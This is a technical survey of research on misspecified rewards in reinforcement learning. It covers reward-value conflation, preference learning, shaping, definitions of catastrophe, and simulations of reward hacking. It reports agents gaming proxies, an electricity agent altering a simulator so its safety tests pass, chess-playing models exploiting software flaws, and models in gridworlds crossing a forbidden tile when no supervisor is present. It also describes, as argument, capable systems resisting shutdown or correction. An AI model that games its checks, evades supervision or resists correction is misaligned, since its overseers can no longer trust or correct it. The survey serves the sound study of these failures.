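In an MDP, the difference between ends and means is the difference between reward and value. The reward r(s) is what a state is worth while the agent is in it. The value V*(s) also counts everything that follows if the agent acts optimally from then on. In chess, having a queen can give a position high value, but it earns no reward.

Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average reward. Total reward can grow without limit in this setting, so they define value by how far each later reward exceeds or falls short of the best achievable average, r*:

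V*(s) = E[Σₜ (r(sₜ) − r*)]

(Strictly, they take the limit of the discounted sum as γ approaches 1.) A proxy *conflates* reward and value if it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and at most 1, apart from rescaling or adding a constant. They call β the *degree of conflation*. When β is 1, the proxy rewards value alone.

Marklund and colleagues built a small MDP to show that such a proxy can fail badly, even though it rewards the agent for being where a sensible person would want it to be.

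### Three states

This is the three-state problem mentioned earlier, in which the scarce resource is time.

| State | True reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | If the agent chooses to move, it reaches the instrumental goal with probability e, and otherwise remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | The agent either stays or moves on to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | The agent returns to the common state |

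The best policy always moves on. A full circuit takes 1/e steps in the common state on average, plus one step in each of the other two, and earns M − 1. The best average reward is therefore

(M − 1)/(1/e + 2) = e(M − 1)/(1 + 2e)

The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns M/20 per step, while moving on earns an average of e(M + M/20)/(1 + 2e). Staying earns more whenever e is below 1/19. With M = 20 and e = 0.01, staying earns 1 per step and moving on earns about 0.21, so the agent stays for ever. Its true reward is −1 per step, compared with 0.19 for the best policy.

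The proxy still gives twenty times as much reward at the terminal goal as at the instrumental one. But an agent that collects the larger reward then spends about a hundred steps in the common state, receiving no reward. At e = 1/15, the same proxy is harmless because the wait is only about fifteen steps. Moving on to the terminal goal then scores 1.24, and the agent follows the best policy.

### How little conflation is enough

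When M = 20, e = 0.01 and the common state's value is set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.8. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of any state but almost the highest value, because it is one step away from a reward of 20. Each 0.01 of conflation therefore adds about 0.2 to the instrumental goal's proxy reward.

| Degree of conflation | Proxy average from staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy average from moving on | True average of the agent's policy |
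|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.21 | −1 |

The proxy that gives M/20 has a degree of about 0.10, well above the switching point of 0.061. At e = 1/15, its degree rises slightly to 0.11, but the switching point rises to 0.13.

When e is small, the switching point is roughly e + 1/M, so a rarer and larger terminal reward makes the problem more sensitive to conflation. Marklund and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for any minimum degree of conflation β*, however small, if M is large enough and e is small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has a true average reward of −1. In their proof, M above 9/β*² and e below β*/3 are sufficient. For β* = 0.1, that means M above 900 and e below 0.033, although the table shows the same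 failure with M at only 20.

A small angle between the proxy and the true reward gives little protection here. With M = 20, the M/20 proxy is about 5 degrees from the true reward, measured over long-run state frequencies. A tilt of 2.9 degrees towards the instrumental goal is enough to change the agent's policy at e = 0.01, while 5.6 degrees is needed at e = 1/15. The reachable frequencies form a triangle that becomes flatter as e falls, because no policy can visit the terminal goal often. The true reward points almost at right angles to the triangle's long upper edge, so a slight tilt moves the agent's policy to the other end of that edge.

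Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two properties of the environment:

- some states have high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
- some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

### Beyond the example

The theorem applies only to the three-state problem. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments with the same two properties, but leave a general theorem to future work.

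They also consider their definition of conflation too restrictive for real settings, because it requires the proxy to be an exact mixture of r and V*. This requirement is easily met with three states, where changing the reward of one state was enough, but with a thousand states a proxy can differ from the true reward in nearly a thousand independent ways, only one of which is towards V*. A learned reward that gives too much reward to a few promising states would usually fall outside the definition, even though it might trap an agent in the same way.

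They call the outcome severe because no policy in the example has a lower average. This is a different standard from the one they use for catastrophic outcomes in other work. With M = 20 and e = 0.01, the agent loses only 1.19 per step compared with the best policy, but the loss grows with M. If M is 2,000, the best average is 19.6, and an agent with the M/20 proxy still earns −1.

The more realistic cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats obsessive compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, at first for perhaps a minute and later for longer. If its learned reward function assigns reward to short periods of resistance, and cured patients leave, the therapist can get the most reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. A provider who noticed this would presumably fix it, but the agent might then start repeating another intermediate step, which would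 need its own fix.

In another case, the principal's terminal goal is for the agent to shut down, and the proxy also rewards steps towards shutdown. The agent may then keep running so that it can repeat those steps. Here the proxy directly rewards behaviour that requires staying on, whereas the usual argument is that an agent avoids shutdown because it can't pursue its goal once it is off.

### How human choices produce the error

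A designer can conflate means with ends by adding rewards for progress by hand, but the conflation can also arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard algorithm assumes that the probability of each choice depends only on the difference in total reward within the two clips.

People also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid where the only reward is treasure in one corner. Under the standard assumption, a person should be indifferent between two clips if neither reaches the treasure. But people are likely to choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

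*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, models this with the *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards along the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues shows what happens when people choose this way but the algorithm assumes they count only reward.

1. A person compares two one-step clips that start in the same state s and end in states a and b.
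2. She scores them r(s) + V(a) and r(s) + V(b). Since r(s) cancels, her choice depends only on V(a) − V(b).
3. The algorithm scores them r̂(s) + r̂(a) and r̂(s) + r̂(b), where r̂ is the reward it is fitting. It explains her choice by r̂(a) − r̂(b).
4. With unlimited data, the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons link all the states together, directly or through other states, then r̂ equals V plus a constant.

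The reward function that the algorithm has learned is really a value function. This result holds for any value estimates the person has, including mistaken ones. If she wrongly believes that a door leads to the treasure, the learned function will reward the robot for standing at that door.

In the three-state problem with M = 20 and e = 0.01, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8, apart from a constant. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 18.6 per step, and moving on earns an average of 0.38. Theorem 3 states that, if the person's values are correct, the agent stays there whenever

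M > (1 + e + e²)/(1 − e²)

The right-hand side is 1.01 at e = 0.01 and 1.08 at e = 1/15. The shorter wait that made the M/20 proxy harmless therefore doesn't help here.

The agent's behavior depends little on the assumption of unlimited data. Under the model, a person starting from the common state who compares a clip that remains there with one that reaches the instrumental goal would prefer the first only about once in 120 million comparisons. No real dataset could measure this gap of 18.6 accurately, but the agent would still stay at the instrumental goal if the fitted gap were 1.

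With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value rather than value alone. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but their Theorem 3 covers only comparisons of single steps. In the worked example, a mixture with 7 per cent value would be enough to cause severe misalignment.

An algorithm could instead fit reward and value as two separate functions. A clip that passes through a state adds the state's reward to the person's score, while a clip that ends there adds the state's value, so a suitable variety of clips can help distinguish the two. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that an agent can infer people's goals this way whatever they believe about the future, provided that they choose by bootstrapped return. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and that a small remaining error can do severe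 harm.

### Ladders, boats and bicycles

The best-known example of this fault in a learned reward comes from a *Montezuma's Revenge* agent that stalled at the top of a ladder. Marklund and colleagues credit the experiment to a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, but Van Roy attributes it in his lecture notes to Christiano and others in 2017. The game has both properties from the three-state problem. According to Marklund and colleagues, an agent that gets the key and completes the level can earn nothing more, but it can return to the top rung any number of times. A video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it climbs. This suggests conflation, but it doesn't establish how much of the learned reward was value.

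In another game from the same study, *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect inside. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also gave credit for almost catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate fault.

Hand-written rewards have produced similar loops, including the one in the boat race, where the targets were only meant to guide the boat round the course. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. By their own account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.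 It earned more reward on the part of each lap when it approached the goal. Marklund and colleagues write instead that the agent circled the goal.

Rewarding progress can also do harm when the agent has no loop to exploit. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* examines published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to staying parked. In a simplified illustration, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road, although its passengers value those stretches only if they arrive. It loses 1 for crashing, so a car that crashes after four stretches earns 3, while a parked car earns 0.

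### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers reward progress because an agent that receives a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it even once. *Reward shaping* adds rewards to speed up learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that does not change which policy is best.

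The designer first chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a score, such as minus its distance from the goal. At each step, the agent then receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

on top of the original reward. Over an endless run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

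Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel and the total shaping reward depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, leaving the policies' ranking and regret unchanged. This holds for any bounded potential, so a designer with mistaken ideas about how to reach the goal may slow learning but won't change the best policy.

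Klassen's example has four positions in a row leading to a goal. Each move between them gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forwards gives 2 and a step back gives -1. The agent can then gain 1 by going forwards and back, and can repeat this for ever. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving forwards adds 3 to the reward and moving back subtracts 3. Going forwards and back then gives a total of -2, as it did without shaping.

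Even the values that trapped the agent in the three-state problem can be used safely as potentials. The next table uses 0, 18.6 and 19.8 as potentials, with M = 20, e = 0.01 and no discounting.

| Action | True reward | Expected bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try to leave the common state | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |
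| Move on to the terminal goal | −1 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| Return to the common state | 20 | −19.81 | 0.19 |

Staying at the instrumental goal now earns no bonus, because the agent's potential doesn't change. Every action of the best policy has the same expected total reward, and other actions have lower totals, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. Klassen notes that using V* as the potential makes learning easy. A designer who knew V* exactly would hardly need to train the agent, but Klassen suggests trying to approximate it.

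Subtracting the best average, 0.19, from each total gives the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one in that state. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and others noted in a 2024 study that rewarding the exact advantage preserves the best policies. In that study's experiments, however, agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage performed poorly. Errors in an approximation may not cancel out the way differences in potential do.

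Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Other bonuses can be safe in a particular environment, as the M/20 proxy was at e = 1/15, but the designer has to know enough about that environment to tell whether they are.

Wiewiora explains the result another way in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learning algorithms estimate the long-run value of each action and update that estimate with experience. An algorithm that uses the potential to set its initial estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonuses. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it. Experience does not remove an ordinary bonus, such as one for reaching the top of a ladder, because that bonus is part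 of the objective.

The guarantee can fail if a run stops after T steps, because a term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains and the agent may gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. For undiscounted tasks that end, Klassen's version of the theorem avoids this by giving the end state a potential of zero. Shaping also preserves whatever policy the original reward favours, including a harmful one. If a reward learned from human choices already contains value, shaping can't repair it unless someone can separate the reward from the value.

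Many designers don't use potential-based shaping. Knox finds that 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars used reward shaping. He examined eight of those 13 closely, and none kept the shaping rewards explicitly separate from the true reward or used a recognised safe method. The practical benefit of potential-based shaping may also be modest in complex tasks. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study that trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, found that it sped up learning only marginally, but was less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the size of the bonuses and therefore easier to tune.

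## Capable optimisers and catastrophic outcomes

Even the worst available policy can do little harm to a principal, as in the three-state problem. Calling a loss catastrophic requires a baseline to compare it with. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that catastrophic risk comes from an agent's extraordinary competence, and that an incompetent agent with the same faulty objective would be safe.

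### Turning up the optimising power

Cross and colleagues represent capability by a number k, the agent's optimising power. At k = 0, the agent leaves the starting probabilities of the world's states unchanged. As k grows, the agent shifts probability towards the states that the proxy rates highest. One way to model this is to reweight each state's starting probability by e^(k × proxy value), as in training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

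In their example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The proxy is correct except that it gives the crash a value of 1. For illustration, the table uses starting probabilities of 0.001 for the crash and 0.333 for each of the other settings.

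| Optimising power k | Average proxy value | Average true value | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 14% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

Up to a power of about 16, the agent mainly stops trains from turning unnecessarily, and the crash is too rare to matter much. Beyond that, the better the agent pursues the same objective, the more harm it does. Increasing power helps at first only because crashes were rare to begin with. If all four settings started out equally likely, the average true value would fall as soon as power increased.

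Cross and colleagues prove that when no state has a true value of 1, the top of the scale, some proxy that is wrong about only one state leads to the worst state as power grows. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so a test to exclude such a proxy would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. States with a true value of 1 give some protection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states have a true value of 1 and the rest differ in value. A proxy that guarantees the worst outcome then has to underrate all 50 and overrate the worst state, which takes 51 errors. These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but a single random error would rarely fall on the worst state and also rate it above all the others.

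### What to measure a catastrophe against

Cross and colleagues use the word "catastrophic", without qualification, only for proxies that lead to the worst achievable value. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that a capable and malicious agent would bring about that outcome, whereas most worry about AI concerns agents that are indifferent to what people want. People who clear a rainforest harm its animals, but much less than if they had set out to torture them. The best achievable value is no better as a benchmark, because an outcome can fall far short of it, and so have large regret, without being harmful.

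Marklund and colleagues use two benchmarks that lie between these extremes. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the principal's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without that information. Controlled by such an agent, the robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold that the analyst sets between the two values.

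*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same three researchers, changes both benchmarks. The *baseline value* is the principal's expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is her expected return from a sequence of states that is unrelated to her preferences and follows the probability distribution with the shortest description, as a computer program. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

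V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

So η is the share of the existing benefits that the agent destroys. In the paper's grid example, people gradually move the world towards a good square. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the position they have already reached and 3.7 from the further progress they would make. The orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

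A second example uses the building game Minecraft. In a world of a billion blocks, each with 440 possible contents, a state drawn at random will almost certainly contain neither a city nor the giant spider-shaped buildings that the designer dreads. Twelve symbols of Python can describe this distribution, but according to the paper, no program that short could describe anything its designer wanted. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city had the shortest description.

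The paper calls benchmarks like the primordial value problematic because they are valid only if a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do great harm, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. The orthogonal value removes this circularity. It doesn't alter the main theorem below, because that theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, and under that assumption anything chosen without regard to the principal's preferences has the same expected reward.

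Both definitions average over the designer's uncertainty before deployment, which can hide a disaster. Suppose a design in the grid example has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything and otherwise leaves the baseline intact. Its expected return is 7.0, so it is only 0.1-catastrophic.

### How much a safe objective has to say

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calls a reward function *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. A *deontological* objective depends on the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. A capable agent, in the paper's sense, knows exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and picks the best policy for its proxy reward. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns these probabilities.

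The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward, in bits, that a proxy must contain to keep performance at or above the threshold V†:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the corresponding standard deviation of the true reward. D(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good.

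Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case. Policies and outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and chance determines whether it is attainable. The first safe policy leads to the first attainable safe outcome, the second safe policy to the second, and so on. Unsafe policies lead to attainable unsafe outcomes in the same way.

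Suppose, with invented numbers, that one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and 99 per cent of policies are safe. An agent that picks a policy at random is safe 99 per cent of the time, but one that maximises an arbitrary reward is safe only 0.1 per cent of the time. To make a capable agent safe 90 per cent of the time, the proxy must contain at least 8.5 million bits.

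1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and make one group, also chosen at random, attainable. Each outcome then has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.
2. The agent will pick the proxy's favourite outcome in the attainable group. Since the designer doesn't know which group that is, 90 per cent of the million favourites have to be safe on average.
3. Without information, only 0.1 per cent of the favourites would be safe. Raising this to 90 per cent takes at least D(0.9 ‖ 0.001) = 8.5 bits per group.
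4. The groups are independent, so a million of them need a million times as much.

(The general formula gives a weaker bound of 4.8 million bits here, because the σ̄/2 term allows for other distributions of reward.) The designer is in effect listing enough safe outcomes that at least one will turn out to be possible. A plain list with a 90 per cent chance of success would have about 2.3 million entries and take 26 million bits, so the bound isn't far from what a designer would need.

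The same calculation gives the best that a capable agent can do with less information.

| Bits in the proxy | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1 million | 17% |
| 5 million | 60% |
| 9.8 million | 99% |

A designer with a million bits available would do better to leave the agent ignorant. A capable agent's performance would be at least 0.83-catastrophic by the later definition, with 0.99 as the baseline. With more than 9.8 million bits, capability could become an advantage, because a fully informed agent would be safe every time. In this model, the harm requires both capability and a shortage of information.

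### A suitable amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that some capability can be useful even when the proxy contains very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The limited agent starts with equal probability on each of the best uninformed policies, then shifts probability towards those that score well on the proxy, subject to a Kullback–Leibler penalty.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. This η is unrelated to the degree of catastrophe. When the agent begins to optimise, true value rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. As long as those policies sometimes differ in true value, the rate is positive, and a small enough amount of optimisation takes the agent above the contemporary value.

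This is weaker than the claim of "valuable outcomes" in the paper's summary. The theorem guarantees that for any number of bits, some proxy and some level of optimisation give a result above the contemporary value, but it provides no minimum gain and no way to find that level. In a finite version of the worked example, where 99 per cent of policies are already safe, the gain can't exceed one percentage point. The railway table shows a larger gain, from 0.67 to 0.88, but someone who couldn't see the true values would have no reason to stop optimising at that point.

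The claim that simple or random behaviour is safe rests on a definition and an assumption rather than a theorem. The threshold for catastrophe is defined to lie at or below the contemporary value, so the best uninformed policy never counts as catastrophic. The assumption is that this value is high. That is plausible for the paper's main example, a coding agent at an electricity company, which would need considerable skill even to get a software change accepted. It is less plausible for an agent that already controls the circuit breakers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* grants that random actions could be very harmful in some environments, which is why its baseline is the value without any agent.

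### What depends on the objective being fixed

Most of the 8.5 million bits in the worked example are needed because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose instead that the agent first works out which outcomes it can attain, lists them in order and waits for the designer to pick a safe one. In a list of a million, the first safe outcome is on average at about position 1,000, and specifying that position takes about 11 bits.

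The agent might not even need to ask. In the example, policy number 1,000 leads to roughly outcome number 990 billion if it is safe and roughly 10 million if it isn't. An agent that knew how the example worked could therefore tell safe policies from unsafe ones by studying the environment. The agent doesn't do this only because it maximises a proxy that nothing it learns can change. Real environments also contain such evidence. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that people have shaped the world to suit themselves and have evolved to want things it already offers, such as oxygen, so its present state reveals much about their preferences.

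Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only an objective specified once, in advance. They suggest that a designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn preferences from its surroundings. They leave open when these measures would prevent a catastrophe.

Updating the reward works only if the correction comes in time. In one example, an electricity company rewards its agent for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid either change once it noticed, but it was relying on the tests to reveal the problem, and the next sign might be a catastrophic blackout. Having the agent ask the designer questions has a similar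 weakness, because the designer must judge whether an outcome is safe from the agent's description of it.

### Are the conditions realistic?

If rewards are independent across outcomes, learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other blackout. People's preferences don't work like that, and Marklund and colleagues call the independence assumption a limitation. They therefore prove a second theorem in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula is the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

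How much this helps depends on how easily an agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. If the agent could reach the most attainable cell half the time, the requirement in the worked example would drop from 8.5 million bits to 17. Marklund and colleagues argue that it wouldn't drop much in practice. They assume that outcomes in the same cell are equally attainable, so in a predictable world the agent can reach either all of them or none.

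That assumption is hard to accept for the electricity company. In that example, an outcome is a complete record of future events, including the weather. The cell "the power stays on all winter" contains records with mild weather and records with storms, which can't all be possible in the same winter. A capable agent could usually keep the power on whatever the weather, but its chance of producing any particular record is minute, so the cell is far more attainable than its members.

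The best reply is that outcomes within such a broad cell differ in value. The power might stay on because the agent ran the equipment past its safe limits or cut off a neighbouring region. Excluding every such case would split the cell into narrower ones, each harder to attain, and powerful agents are the most likely to find a case the designer didn't exclude. How narrow the cells must be depends on how complicated human preferences are, which neither theorem establishes.

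The paper also estimates the information required too hastily, suggesting that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. The divergence in the formula measures how rare safe outcomes are, not how long the records describing them are. If one record in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however many terabytes it fills. Safe records could be rare enough to require terabytes, since nearly all possible records of that length are meaningless noise. But a designer could exclude most of that noise with a short rule, a possibility that independent rewards rule out.

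The paper's strongest argument doesn't depend on these estimates. People have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so most large changes would make it worse for them. A weak agent can't change much, but a strong one can reach states unlike anything its designers considered, where the objective contains the least information about what they want.

### Objectives from industrial training

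Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines". The theorem is that general in one sense, because it depends only on how much information the proxy contains about the true reward, not on whether the designer wrote the proxy in code, fitted it to human judgements or derived it from written principles.

But the claim is too broad by the paper's own definitions. Language models first learn to predict human text, which is imitation, and the paper classes imitation as deontological. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model then scores the language model's own text, which is closer to judging an action than judging a distant consequence. Penalties for moving away from the original model also depend on the policy. The theorem fits better where developers reward results, such as code that passes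 its tests, and leave the system to find the method.

Developers also often stop training early and deploy a model with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

### Systems that miss their stated objective

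Maier and colleagues question whether training produces agents that maximise their objective at all. They call the common belief that it does the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. It holds only if the trained model does as well on the stated objective, across all the situations it will meet in use, as any model could. They split the shortfall into three parts:

- *approximation error*, because the model's design can't represent the ideal behaviour;
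- *estimation error*, because the training data differ from the situations the model will meet;
- *optimisation error*, because training stops before finding the best model the data allow.

None of the three parts can be negative, and in practice all are positive, so the assumption is false. It would be false even with a perfectly specified objective, and misspecification adds a further gap.

This seems reassuring in light of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an agent that maximises its proxy exactly with full knowledge of the environment. A system that falls short of that has, in effect, limited capability. Maier and colleagues come close to this view when they mention stopping training early as a source of optimisation error and later recommend it as a way to leave a safety margin.

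Estimation error is different because it changes what the system learns to pursue. Their example is an image classifier that learns to associate leafy backgrounds with insects and then fails to recognise an insect against a different background. An agent that makes a comparable mistake could competently pursue a distorted version of its proxy. If the distortion adds no information about what people want, the distorted proxy contains at most as many bits about the true reward as the original. The theorem's lower bound stays the same, so the distorted proxy is no more likely to meet it and may fall further short.

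Missing the objective is therefore less worrying if it makes the system less competent, and more worrying if the system remains competent at something else. Maier and colleagues don't show which is more common, since even a tiny error makes their assumption false. A chess program can play imperfectly and still beat every human opponent. They also cite an experiment in which AI models told to beat a strong chess engine often exploited flaws in the software to register a win, even though the models were far from perfect optimisers.

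Maier and colleagues then argue that capable systems will tend to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and keeps its goal. They note that some philosophers dispute whether this tendency is inevitable. The dispute also matters for Marklund and colleagues' theorem. A designer who can revise an objective as the agent learns may need 11 bits rather than 8.5 million, but if the agent successfully resists revision, its current objective becomes fixed.

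## Simulations of misspecified rewards

Simulations can show whether ordinary training finds the harmful policies that the theorems prove exist, and how much true reward the principal loses as a result. Each simulation tests only one environment and one training method at a time. It needs a true reward that researchers can calculate but the agent never receives, a proxy reward for the agent to maximise, and a way to vary how well the agent optimises. Researchers can then plot both rewards as optimisation increases and see whether the two diverge.

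### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, observed that reports of reward hacking were common but nobody had studied it systematically. They built four environments: a traffic simulator in which the agent drives some of the cars, a pandemic simulator in which it sets social distancing rules, a model of a patient with diabetes in which it chooses insulin doses, and the Atari game *Riverraid*.

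Each environment has a true reward and at least one proxy with a known fault. Some proxies measure the right things but weight them incorrectly. Others use the wrong concept, such as speed in place of travel time. One has the wrong scope, because it measures traffic only near a junction.

| Environment | Fault | Proxy | Did true reward fall as capability rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
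| Traffic | Weights | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Concept | Counts speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Weights | Gives health too little weight | No |
| Pandemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Diabetes | Concept | Counts medical risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |
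| *Riverraid* | Weights | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| *Riverraid* | Concept | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, the precision of its actions and the accuracy of its observations. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies. Wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and wrong concepts in three out of four. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which moderate errors in the weights often did little harm, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

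The speed proxy shows how performance on the true objective can fall suddenly as the agent's neural network gets larger. Cars on a slip road are trying to join a busy highway, and the agent controls one of them. With a small network, the agent's car merges, but with a larger one it stops on the slip road and stays there. Stopping raises the average speed because merging would slow down the many cars already on the highway. However, the stopped car never completes its journey, so average travel time gets worse.

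As an invented example, suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the agent's car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. But once the stopped car has been on the road for more than 140 seconds, average travel time is worse than if it had merged, and it keeps growing for as long as the car waits. The proxy, average speed, doesn't reflect this growing loss because the stopped car's speed stays at zero however long it waits.

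A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning, because those networks had not yet found the option of stopping. The stronger pump at the village well had a similar effect, but it created the new option by changing the environment rather than the agent.

### Side effects on small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of nine small games. Five of them have an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wants. In one game, based on the puzzle *Sokoban*, the agent must push a box aside to reach its goal, and only the hidden reward penalises pushing the box where it cannot be retrieved. *SafeLife* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests for side effects in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for creating or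 removing certain patterns, and a separate score records how much it disturbs the others.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds into text and tested four language models for 100 episodes each, with at most 50 steps per episode. In the *Sokoban* game, every model's average observed reward exceeded its average hidden reward by 6 to 10 points, out of a maximum of about 45. In another game, a short route crosses a forbidden tile, and the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one.

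The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but not the goal or the rewards, so a low hidden score might only reflect that missing information. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat race, where the intended task is to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden score of −9.1 without instructions and 22.0 when told to complete laps. A related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.4 without the instruction. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem, but the instruction closed just over half the gap between the two models.

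They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward using Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the models scored near the minimum before training. In the supervisor game, two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden one. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training stopped before it fully converged.

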